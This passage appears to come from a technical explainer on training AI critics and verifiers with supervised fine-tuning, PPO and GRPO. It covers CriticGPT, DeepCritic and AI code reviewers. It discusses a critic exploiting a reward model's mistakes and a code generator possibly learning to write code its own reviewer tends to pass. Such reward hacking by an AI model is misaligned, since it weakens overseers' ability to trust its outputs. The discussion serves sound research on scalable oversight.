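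Zhang and colleagues added a weighted term to their loss for a different purpose, to train the verifier to write correct solutions as well as check them. This improved verification on every task they tried, although too much solution-writing data made verification worse. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped, perhaps because the critiques contained different mistakes and the model was less likely to memorise any one of them.

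### What imitation achieved

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on their 76,321 AutoMathCritique critiques. With this critic, the policy's accuracy rose from 54.81% to 63.31% on GSM8K and from 17.22% to 24.26% on MATH. A 70-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy to 76.88% on GSM8K and 33.94% on MATH. These results were not far below the 79.52% and 39.98% that the policy reached with critiques from GPT-4o, the model that wrote the training data.

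The gains came mostly on hard questions. Xi and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, sorted the questions into five levels by how often the policy was right, and found that the critic made little difference on the easiest ones. That is partly unavoidable, since a question the policy answers correctly 95% of the time leaves only 5 percentage points to gain.

Two other results from the same experiments are less favorable to the critic. Xi and colleagues also trained a policy to correct itself, using their correction data with the critiques removed. It reached 60.1% on GSM8K and 24.2% on MATH, so on MATH a separate critic gave almost no advantage for a single revision. With a majority vote over five attempts, the critic was ahead by 8.2 points on GSM8K and 4.6 on MATH. Revision with the 8-billion-parameter critic also seems to have made many right answers wrong. Xi and colleagues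 report the critic's helpfulness on MATH as 16.2%. If that is the share of wrong answers corrected, those corrections alone would have raised accuracy to about 30.6%. The measured accuracy of 24.26% would then imply that revision made over a third of the originally right answers wrong.

In DeepCritic, Yang and colleagues used far fewer examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,500 of their long, double-checked critiques, and its average F1 score on six sets of mathematical solutions rose from 34.1 to 54.1. F1 here is the harmonic mean of how often the critic approves a right solution and how often it finds the first wrong step in a wrong one. The score is low if either rate is low, so a critic that approves 95% of right solutions but finds the error in only 20% of wrong ones scores 33.

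The fine-tuned model came close to the 54.6 scored by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the much larger model that had written its training critiques. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same size as the fine-tuned model and was trained to reason at length, scored 63.4 without any critique training. Training to reason carefully about mathematics apparently improved verdicts more than training on 4,500 critiques.

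### Better verdicts without better revisions

Xie and colleagues trained their critic for code on critiques written with test results as hints. Their SFT stage shows most clearly what a critic can fail to learn by imitation. They measured verdicts by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect programs. The table compares the critic's results on CodeContests before and after SFT. The policy solved 7.88% of these problems at the first attempt.

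| | Before SFT | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macro F1 of verdicts | 61.2 | 68.6 |
| Right programs approved (estimate) | 66% | 37% |
| Wrong programs approved (estimate) | 19% | 4% |
| Repair rate | 2.30% | 3.52% |
| Damage rate | 1.82% | 3.03% |
| Accuracy after revision | 8.36% | 8.36% |

The critic's verdicts improved by 7 points, but accuracy after revision didn't change. Revisions based on its advice corrected more wrong answers, but they also made more correct answers wrong, which cancelled out the gain.

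The two estimated rows, calculated from the separate F1 scores for right and wrong programs and the 7.88% starting accuracy, help explain this. The paper lists the higher F1 score under programs that passed, which is impossible when 92% of programs are wrong, so the labels are apparently swapped. On these estimates, SFT made the critic much harsher. Macro F1 rose because the critic stopped approving most of the wrong programs it used to approve, but it also began rejecting most of the right ones. The rejected right programs made up about 5% of all programs, and revision broke 3.03%.

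Most of the training programs were probably wrong too, which would have taught the critic that rejection is the usual outcome.

### Why imitation falls short

The SFT loss depends on how closely the critic predicts the words of the example critique, but some of those words affect what the policy does far more than others. Suppose the example places the error in step 2, and the critic gives "2" a probability of 0.1. That token adds 2.3 to the loss. Three or four words of ordinary phrasing at probability 0.5 add about as much. Training can therefore lower the loss as much by teaching the critic phrasing as by teaching it to find the error. The loss also gives no credit for a differently worded critique that would have led the policy to fix the program.

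A mismatch between the training data and the critic's own writing adds to the problem. Critique-RL notes that critiques from a stronger supervisor often differ a lot from what the learner would write. During SFT, the critic predicts the next word of a good critique that someone else has begun, but in use it has to continue from its own words. If it wrongly accepts step 2, for example, it has to continue from a kind of mistake that is rare in its training data, and it has had little practice at recovering. DeepCritic tries to provide some of this practice with examples in which a first judgement is overturned. The answers in the training data may also differ from those the critic sees in use, if they came from a different policy.

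### Whose critiques to imitate

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, tested how much the source of the critiques matters. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B either on its own critiques or on critiques from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. In both cases the critique had to end with the correct result. They then had each model criticise and correct another model's answers to AIME 2024 problems.

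| Training | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Its own critiques | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 23.3% | 40.0% |

The stronger model's critiques did better, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap between the last two rows is two problems. The critic also wrote the corrections, so the experiment measures problem solving more than advice. The model trained on its own critiques averaged 60.2% when it solved the same problems directly, which is apparently better than it did when correcting an existing answer.

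Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on an existing set of short critiques. Its accuracy at solving AIME 2024 problems fell from 55.6% to 44.8%, whereas long critiques from either source raised it to 60.2%. A model that has learned to reason for thousands of words probably loses some of that habit when it imitates brief comments. The short critiques also covered different questions, so length may not fully explain the drop.

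The benefit of training on a stronger model's critiques seems to conflict with GASP, the self-play method in which a model learned much more from its own repairs than from GPT-5's. The difference may be how familiar the text was to the model being trained. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's writing, so DeepSeek-R1's critiques were both better than its own and in a familiar style. Developers who plan to use a stronger model's critiques would benefit from first checking how much probability the critic assigns to them.

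### Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering

A critic can also learn from its own successes. *STaR* (2022), short for "self-taught reasoner", introduced the procedure for models that solve problems:

1. Sample a chain of reasoning for each problem.
2. Keep the ones that reach the correct answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on them.
4. Repeat with the newly trained model as the sampler.

For a critic, the samples are critiques, and the filter keeps those that reach a correct verdict or lead to a correct revision. The training text is then in the critic's own style, and each round updates it.

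This is close to reinforcement learning. If *R* is 1 for a critique that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of

*R* × ∇ log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

over critiques that the critic samples. A passing critique pushes the model exactly as an SFT example would, and a failing one contributes nothing. *STaR* follows this gradient only roughly, because it takes many training steps on one batch of samples before drawing new ones.

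In the Critique-RL experiments, Xi and colleagues compared plain SFT with STaR rounds, which kept critiques that led to correct revisions. The policy and critic were the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size and test set | No critic | SFT critic | STaR critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, MATH | 36.90 | 44.24 | 44.38 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 66.03 | 69.14 | 71.95 |
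| 3B, AQuA | 50.00 | 46.46 | 50.39 |
| 7B, MATH | 45.74 | 51.84 | 54.06 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 75.66 | 78.77 | 80.52 |
| 7B, AQuA | 63.39 | 59.45 | 57.87 |

STaR beat SFT in five of the six cases, usually by 2 to 4 points. In the sixth, the larger model on AQuA, the critic's verdict accuracy rose from 68.67% to 72.18%, but accuracy after revision, which was already below the score with no critic, fell further.

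Filtering by verdict is riskier, because it lets through lucky guesses. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on its own reasoning, keeping the reasoning whenever the judge had picked the answer that the dataset marked as better. On general chat answers, its accuracy over three rounds was 67.42%, 67.05% and 66.10%, no better than the untrained model's 67.75%. A judge that is right 67% of the time might know the answer in a third of cases and guess in the rest, in which case about half of the reasoning kept comes from lucky guesses. On mathematics, code and logic, where faulty reasoning is less likely to end in the right choice, the same procedure raised accuracy from 72.33% to 78.10%.

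Discarding the failures also wastes information. Mahan and colleagues got 73.9% on the chat answers by training on pairs of right and wrong judgements with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Filtering can't help with answers that the critic never criticises successfully, because no critiques of them reach the next round.

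### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen critiques that the critic already writes from time to time. If 1% of its critiques succeed, a batch of eight has an 8% chance of containing a success, and if 20% succeed, the chance is 83%. Supervised fine-tuning can raise the success rate enough that batches often contain a success to reward. It also teaches the critic a fixed format, so that a program can find the verdict and score it.

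Most developers therefore start with SFT. Yang and colleagues describe their 4,500 critiques as a way to teach the format of careful critiquing before reinforcement learning. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) fine-tunes a critic and then improves it with a reward model and PPO. Xie and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to their SFT critic, which had gained nothing over self-critique.

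SFT on critiques can be a good starting point for reinforcement learning even when it raises scores only slightly. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% before training and 41.3% after SFT on its own critiques. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions and to a third that had been fine-tuned on its own correct solutions. The version trained on critiques reached the highest scores, often above 47%.

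## Training with a reward model and PPO

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every critique. Tests and reference answers can supply one for contest problems, but most requests to a coding assistant come with neither. For CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors rate several critiques of the same answer, trained a reward model to predict their rankings, and used PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI had already used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT.

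### Rating critiques

Most of the training data was code in which a contractor had just planted a bug. The same contractor then compared four critiques of that code. Three came from language models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The form used a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the critique point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
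| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | Misses some | Mentions all |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

The reward model is trained only on the answers to the last question. The other answers show why a contractor preferred one critique to another, which matters because a critique can find a serious bug and also make a false claim. The instructions told contractors to prefer accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, but each contractor had to decide how much a false claim should count against finding a real bug.

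McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or whether it nitpicked or invented problems. Contractors also tended to rate their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique. Ratings were more consistent within a comparison than between tasks, so the researchers compared critiques of the same code instead of assuming that a score of 5 meant the same quality on every task.

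### Turning rankings into a reward

A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next token. Write *r*(*c*) for the number it gives critique *c* of a particular answer. The model's estimate of the chance that people prefer critique *a* to critique *b* is

σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A difference of 1 means a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 means 95%. If people did prefer *a*, the loss for this pair is

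−log σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

OpenAI gives this loss in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of four texts contains six pairs, and the loss for the ranking is the average of the six pairs' losses.

Suppose a contractor ranks four critiques, A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 0.5, 1 and −1. The reward model puts B and C in the wrong order.

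| Pair | Difference in reward | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.31 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.05 |
| B over C | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| C over D | 2 | 0.13 |

The average is 0.31, and the misordered pair contributes about half of the total. Training therefore mostly raises B's reward and lowers C's. The InstructGPT team kept all the pairs from one ranking in a single training example, because shuffling the pairs from all rankings into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass.

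The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning until a developer fixes a zero point. The InstructGPT team did this by shifting the rewards so that human-written answers averaged 0.

Disagreement among labelers limits how accurate a reward model can be. On ordinary answers, InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the preferences of labelers from their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6%. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on all their critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's comparison data as they could.

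### Optimizing the critic with PPO

The critic could now raise its score by writing better critiques or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If contractors slightly preferred confident critiques, for example, the critic might learn to sound certain about everything. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With *p* for the critic's probability of writing the critique and *p*₀ for the starting model's, the reward becomes

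*r*(*c*) − β × log(*p*(*c*) / *p*₀(*c*))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the critic's own critiques, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two models differ.

Suppose β = 0.02 and two critiques are 300 tokens each. The reward model scores the first 2.0, and its tokens are on average 3.4% more likely under the critic than under the starting model. The log ratio is about 10, so the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 1.8. The second critique scores 2.3, but its tokens are on average 14% more likely. Its log ratio is about 40, so the penalty is 0.8 and the final reward is only 1.5. The same log ratio brings the same penalty whether it comes from a genuine improvement or an exploit, so a large β also holds back useful learning.

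PPO adds a separate limit on how much one update changes the critic. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the critic being updated, divided by its probability when the critic wrote the critique. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ × *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside, and ε is often 0.2. The advantage *A* measures how much better the critique turned out than expected. The expectation is the value network's prediction. If that was 0.8 and the critique earned 1.8, the advantage is roughly 1.

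Suppose a token had probability 0.10 in that critique. Raising it to 0.12 makes ρ 1.2 and the objective 1.2. Raising it to 0.15 leaves the objective at 1.2, so this token contributes no gradient above 0.12. If the advantage were −1 instead, lowering the probability to 0.08 would improve the objective from −1 to −0.8, and lowering it further would not improve it. The minimum matters when an update moves a token's probability in the wrong direction. If the probability rose to 0.15 with an advantage of −1, the clipped term would be −1.2 and the unclipped term −1.5. The objective uses the smaller value, −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

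*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead scored 0.74, and updates with no limit scored −0.39. That KL penalty measured change since the last update, so the result doesn't show that the penalty for drifting from the starting model is unnecessary. Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but doesn't prevent it from moving. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a stricter constraint that needs less compute.

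PPO is awkward to use because it requires training a second large network, the value network. The InstructGPT team initialized theirs from the reward model, which had already been trained to score answers, but they still had to train it further. Xie and colleagues found their value network unstable when they tried using PPO to train a critique model for code.

### Searching for a longer critique

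PPO made CriticGPT cautious. It made fewer claims than ChatGPT and more of them were right, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search when the critic was in use, called Force Sampling Beam Search. Each of CriticGPT's comments follows a quoted passage of the code, called a highlight, and the search makes the critic keep adding highlights:

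1. Force the critic to begin a highlight, and sample four continuations.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending of each, force another highlight and sample four continuations of each. Keep the best two of these eight.
4. Repeat the third step until there have been four rounds in all.

This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

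reward + *b* × number of highlights

where *b* is a bonus for length. If one critique has a reward of 1.5 and two highlights, and another has 1.1 and four highlights, a bonus below 0.2 favors the first and a bonus above 0.2 the second. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five highlights, and used four highlights for most of their results. A developer can change the setting without retraining anything.

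The same search also improved critiques when ChatGPT wrote them and CriticGPT's reward model chose between them. But they never became as accurate as CriticGPT's, so PPO improved the critic in a way that selection alone couldn't.

The bonus sets a tradeoff between missed bugs and invented ones. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include something false. If each comment had an independent 15% chance of being invented, a critique with two comments would contain at least one invented problem 28% of the time, and one with four comments 48% of the time. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed bug lets bad code pass as good, while an invented one wastes a reader's time or leads them to mark down good code. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best assistant. To find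 out, they would have had to collect a full set of human feedback and train an assistant at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

### CriticGPT's results

On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. The paper reports a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%; the more usual 95% interval would be about 58% to 67%. On planted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time.

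OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, also gives a figure of 63% on natural bugs, but for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques. Both figures are correct, since CriticGPT won 62.7% of the comparisons with ChatGPT. It beat the contractors and ChatGPT by about the same margin, which suggests that ChatGPT's critiques were about as popular as the contractors' even without special training.

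The human critics came from the pool of people OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up, but they still made fewer comments than the models, and some didn't know the libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues think it's surely possible to find people who would do better.

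To express the gain in terms of compute, the researchers trained critics of several sizes and extrapolated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. They call this estimate naive, and it applies to planted bugs, where CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind.

A better test of the training data compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT trained for about as long on ordinary ChatGPT comparisons. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search caught more and raised fewer false alarms. So the critique data helped more than a similar amount of general feedback, even for bugs unlike the planted ones.

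McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of this data was outside the critic's specialty, code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When contractors rated "flawless" answers a second time without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

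CriticGPT chose which answers went to review in the first group, so it may have picked out worse answers as well as helping people see what was wrong with them. Both effects are useful in practice, but the comparison does not separate them. OpenAI also reports that trainers sometimes make mistakes after reading about an invented problem, so false critiques could also have inflated the 24%.

People can remove some of the problems that the critic invents. In another experiment, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented problems and nitpicks, though more than critiques by people alone. No setting of the search was as accurate as these teams of contractors and CriticGPT at the same level of comprehensiveness. But contractors preferred the teams' critiques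 to those by people alone 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's to those by people alone.

The contractors had to separate real problems from nitpicks. For example, a user asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT found a real security hole, because the check would also accept a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`. But it also criticized the code for opening the file only for reading, although the user hadn't asked to write to it.

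McAleese and colleagues list several limits. The code was short and never spanned several files, and they didn't study bugs spread over many lines. Training reduced invented problems, but they remained common. The critiques also didn't help people pick the correct solution to hard competition problems. Most importantly, the researchers never trained an assistant on labels made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would give better labels and so a better assistant, but a critic with consistent biases could pass them on to every label it influences.

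### Rating a critique by the next attempt

A reward model can also learn from the results of a critique, with no human ratings. In *Retroformer*, Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) trained a critic this way for an agent built on GPT-3 or GPT-4, whose weights they couldn't change. When the agent failed a task, the critic, a 7-billion-parameter model, read the record of the attempt and wrote a short diagnosis with a new plan. The agent then tried again with this advice in its prompt. The critic received only failed attempts, so it didn't need to give a verdict.

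Each piece of advice is rated by subtracting the score of the agent's previous attempt from the score of its next one. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the score is the F1 overlap between the words in the agent's answer and the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer was the spinoff series "Teen Titans Go", but the agent answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go". Leaving out "and", three of the agent's five words match, which gives a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.75. Advice that leads to the correct answer is rated +0.25, and advice that leads to the same wrong answer is rated 0. Before training, the critic's advice mostly repeated the steps that had led to the wrong answer. After training, its advice was to look specifically for the spinoff.

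The training has three steps:

1. For each failed attempt, sample two pieces of advice, let the agent retry with each, and mark the one with the higher rating as preferred.
2. Train a reward model to tell preferred advice from rejected advice.
3. Train the critic against the reward model using PPO, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Before the last two steps, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on advice with a positive rating. Only 1,084 of the 3,383 pieces of advice they collected for the Wikipedia questions had one. They set the agent's temperature to zero so that a change in its score would come mostly from the advice. Both retries in a pair follow the same failure and are compared with the same earlier score, so the preference depends only on which retry scored higher.

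This table gives success rates with GPT-3 as the actor. Reflexion is an earlier method in which GPT-3 gives the advice without further training. HotPotQA has the Wikipedia questions, AlfWorld has household tasks described in text, and WebShop has online shopping tasks.

| Method | HotPotQA | AlfWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 34% | 62.7% | 33% |
| Reflexion, 1 retry | 42% | 76.9% | 35% |
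| Retroformer, 1 retry | 48% | 97.8% | 34% |
| Reflexion, 4 retries | 50% | 84.3% | 35% |
| Retroformer, 4 retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

On AlfWorld, Retroformer solved 21 more of the 134 tasks after four retries, a large gain from only 523 training samples. On the other two benchmarks, which had 100 test tasks each, it led by 4 tasks and 1 task after four retries. Yao and colleagues suggest that advice can't replace all the exploration that shopping requires. The results don't show how much PPO contributed, because during testing the critic wrote several pieces of advice and the reward model picked the best.

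Yao and colleagues could have used the agent's score directly as the reward, since it was checkable here. A reward model avoids rerunning the agent for every piece of advice during training, and it can rank advice before the outcome is known. However, the critic is then trained to maximize predicted success, and the prediction can be wrong.

### Code reviewers since CriticGPT

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI later trained for everyday use, as a dedicated part of training the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. CriticGPT influenced the methods, but Trębacz and colleagues consider it unsuitable for deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read the whole code repository and run code, whereas most earlier attempts were given little more than the changed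 lines. Giving GPT-5 the same access made it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and training for review improved it further. Trębacz and colleagues don't describe the reward or the algorithm, so the reviewer may have been trained differently from CriticGPT, though it serves the same purpose.

They chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop reading a noisy reviewer. A comment is worth making if

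*P* × saved cost − checking cost − (1 − *P*) × false alarm cost

is positive, where *P* is the chance that the comment is correct. Suppose checking a comment costs 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 20. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has at least a 31% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste 10 minutes, the chance has to be at least 83%. CriticGPT's bonus for each highlight treats all comments alike, while this rule allows for speculative warnings about serious bugs and rules out most small complaints.

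Trębacz and colleagues want a different balance for a verifier that scores code during training, which they want to catch as many mistakes as possible even though that will make it oversensitive. This verifier can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. They therefore treat the two as separate tasks. A critic trained to help people may be a poor source of reward for a policy, and vice versa.

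By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. These rates of change measure whether people acted on a comment, not whether the comment was right, and they don't count missed bugs.

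Judging a comment directly is hard too. Maja Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, said in a talk of the same title that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. A contractor rating critiques of unfamiliar code would probably have marked such comments as invented, and a reward model trained on those ratings would have learned to give them low scores. Trębacz suggests using developers' reactions and later code changes as another training signal.

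Codex's reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model, so the generator could learn to write code that the reviewer tends to pass. Trębacz and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often the reviewer found useful problems in Codex's code and in human code. They saw no clear sign that the reviewer was weaker on Codex's code, but as its reasoning budget shrank, the share of known bugs it found fell faster on Codex's code than on human code.

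Anthropic also has its model review its own code. Its post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) sets the goal of using as little human review time as possible without causing more incidents or reverted changes. According to paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and only findings that pass the vote reach the developer. The vote filters out invented problems, as CriticGPT's reward model did by scoring critiques. Extra review can be misdirected, though. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds overnight, and the reviewer mostly examined code that was there before the change.

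Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted a fifth more changes. There was no comparison group, so better coding models could account for some of the improvement.

Voting helps less when all the voters miss the same errors. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Using a reviewer other than Claude, such as another company's model, may have made the difference, though a second pass by Claude might have found some of those bugs too. One developer's records also can't establish a general rate.

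## Reinforcement learning from correct verdicts

If developers already know whether an answer is right, a program can score a critique of it, with no human raters and no reward model. The simplest score depends only on the verdict:

*R* = 1 if the verdict matches the answer's label, and 0 otherwise

The program looks for the verdict in a fixed place at the end of the critique. A critique without a readable verdict scores 0.

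Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning doesn't need example critiques. In *SWE-Critix*, 91.3% of the training data had just unit-test results and no example reasoning, which was enough to train on with this method. Training was slow, however, and one pass through the data took about 533 hours on 128 chips, or roughly 68,000 chip-hours.

### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid PPO's value network. That network has to predict the final reward at every token, even though only the finished text earns one. GRPO compares several critiques of the same answer instead:

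1. The critic writes a group of critiques of one answer, often eight.
2. A program gives each critique a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the critique's advantage.
4. Every token in a critique gets that critique's advantage.
5. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, with clipping and a penalty for drift.

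Suppose 2 of 8 critiques give the right verdict and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The two successful critiques get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and the other six get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would produce the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or change of scale.

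For each token, the update then tries to increase

min(ρ × *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × (*p*₀/*p* − log(*p*₀/*p*) − 1)

The first part is PPO's clipped objective. In the second part, *p* is the token's probability under the critic and *p*₀ is its probability under the reference model, usually the critic before reinforcement learning. The expression in brackets is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the critic has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the expression is 0.19, and with *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04 the penalty is about 0.008. Some developers omit the penalty. A program that compares verdicts has no learned preferences for the critic to exploit, so drift from the reference model is probably less dangerous than with a reward model.

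The original version averages over each critique's tokens before averaging over the group. Each token in a failed 2,000-token critique therefore gets a quarter of the penalty that a token in a failed 500-token critique gets, which can let long failures persist.

### Which answers the critic learns from

If all eight critiques of an answer give the right verdict, or all give the wrong one, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that answer. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove more generally that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the update moves the model towards the successful texts and away from the failed ones, and its size is proportional to the group's standard deviation.

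| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If each verdict is right with probability *p*, a group of *G* critiques is unanimous with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. For groups of eight, that is 6% when the critic is right 70% of the time, 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%. More of the training is therefore wasted as the critic improves. Bay and Yearick estimate from solve rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect.

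The GRPO variant DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples others to replace them. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Omitting the division shifts training further towards evenly split groups.

A model that solves a problem half the time usually has some grasp of it, but a critic that gives the right verdict half the time may be guessing. GRPO makes its largest update when half the samples are correct, so if the critic is guessing, that update reinforces lucky guesses. Over many answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones, the updates towards the verdicts "right" and "wrong" cancel out unless some feature distinguishes the two kinds of answer. Ideally that feature is the presence of an error, but it can also be the difficulty of the question.

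In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model to check mathematical solutions, using PPO with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They left out problems that the solver had always or never solved, because these would teach the verifier to judge difficulty rather than correctness. Including those problems lowered accuracy, and the gap grew during training.

With the filter, verdict accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and the critiques became much longer. The 94.5% is slightly inflated because Shi and Jin used the same problems to choose the best version of the verifier. With a majority vote over many critiques, the verifier reached 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025, which they did not use to choose the version.

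### DeepCritic's two sources of labels

Yang and colleagues gave DeepCritic a stricter version of the verdict reward. The critic must name the first wrong step, or state that there is none, and scores 1 only if this matches the label. After SFT on 4,500 long critiques, they trained it with GRPO in two separate runs, each with labels from a different source. Both runs used groups of eight and no KL penalty.

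One source of training data was 40,700 human-labeled solutions from PRM800K. The other was 14,200 solutions labeled by sampling, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continued each solution several times from every step. In a wrong solution, a step is labeled as the first error if all continuations from it and from every later step fail, and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeed. For example, if the success rates after five steps are 90%, 80%, 0%, 0% and 0%, the label is step 3. If the second rate is 40% instead, the procedure discards the solution. A solution with the right answer is kept only if more than half of the continuations from each intermediate step succeed.

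The table gives averages over six test sets. An error counts as found only if the critic names the right step.

| Critic | Errors found | Right solutions approved | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 21.9% | 83.9% | 34.1 |
| After SFT | 40.6% | 82.3% | 54.1 |
| After RL with sampled labels | 53.4% | 78.5% | 63.5 |
| After RL with human labels | 56.9% | 81.9% | 67.1 |
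| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.3% | 87.2% | 63.4 |

Reinforcement learning with human labels helped the critic find many more errors while barely increasing false rejections. It also helped the critic outperform DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size that had done better than the critic trained with SFT alone. That model still approves more correct solutions.

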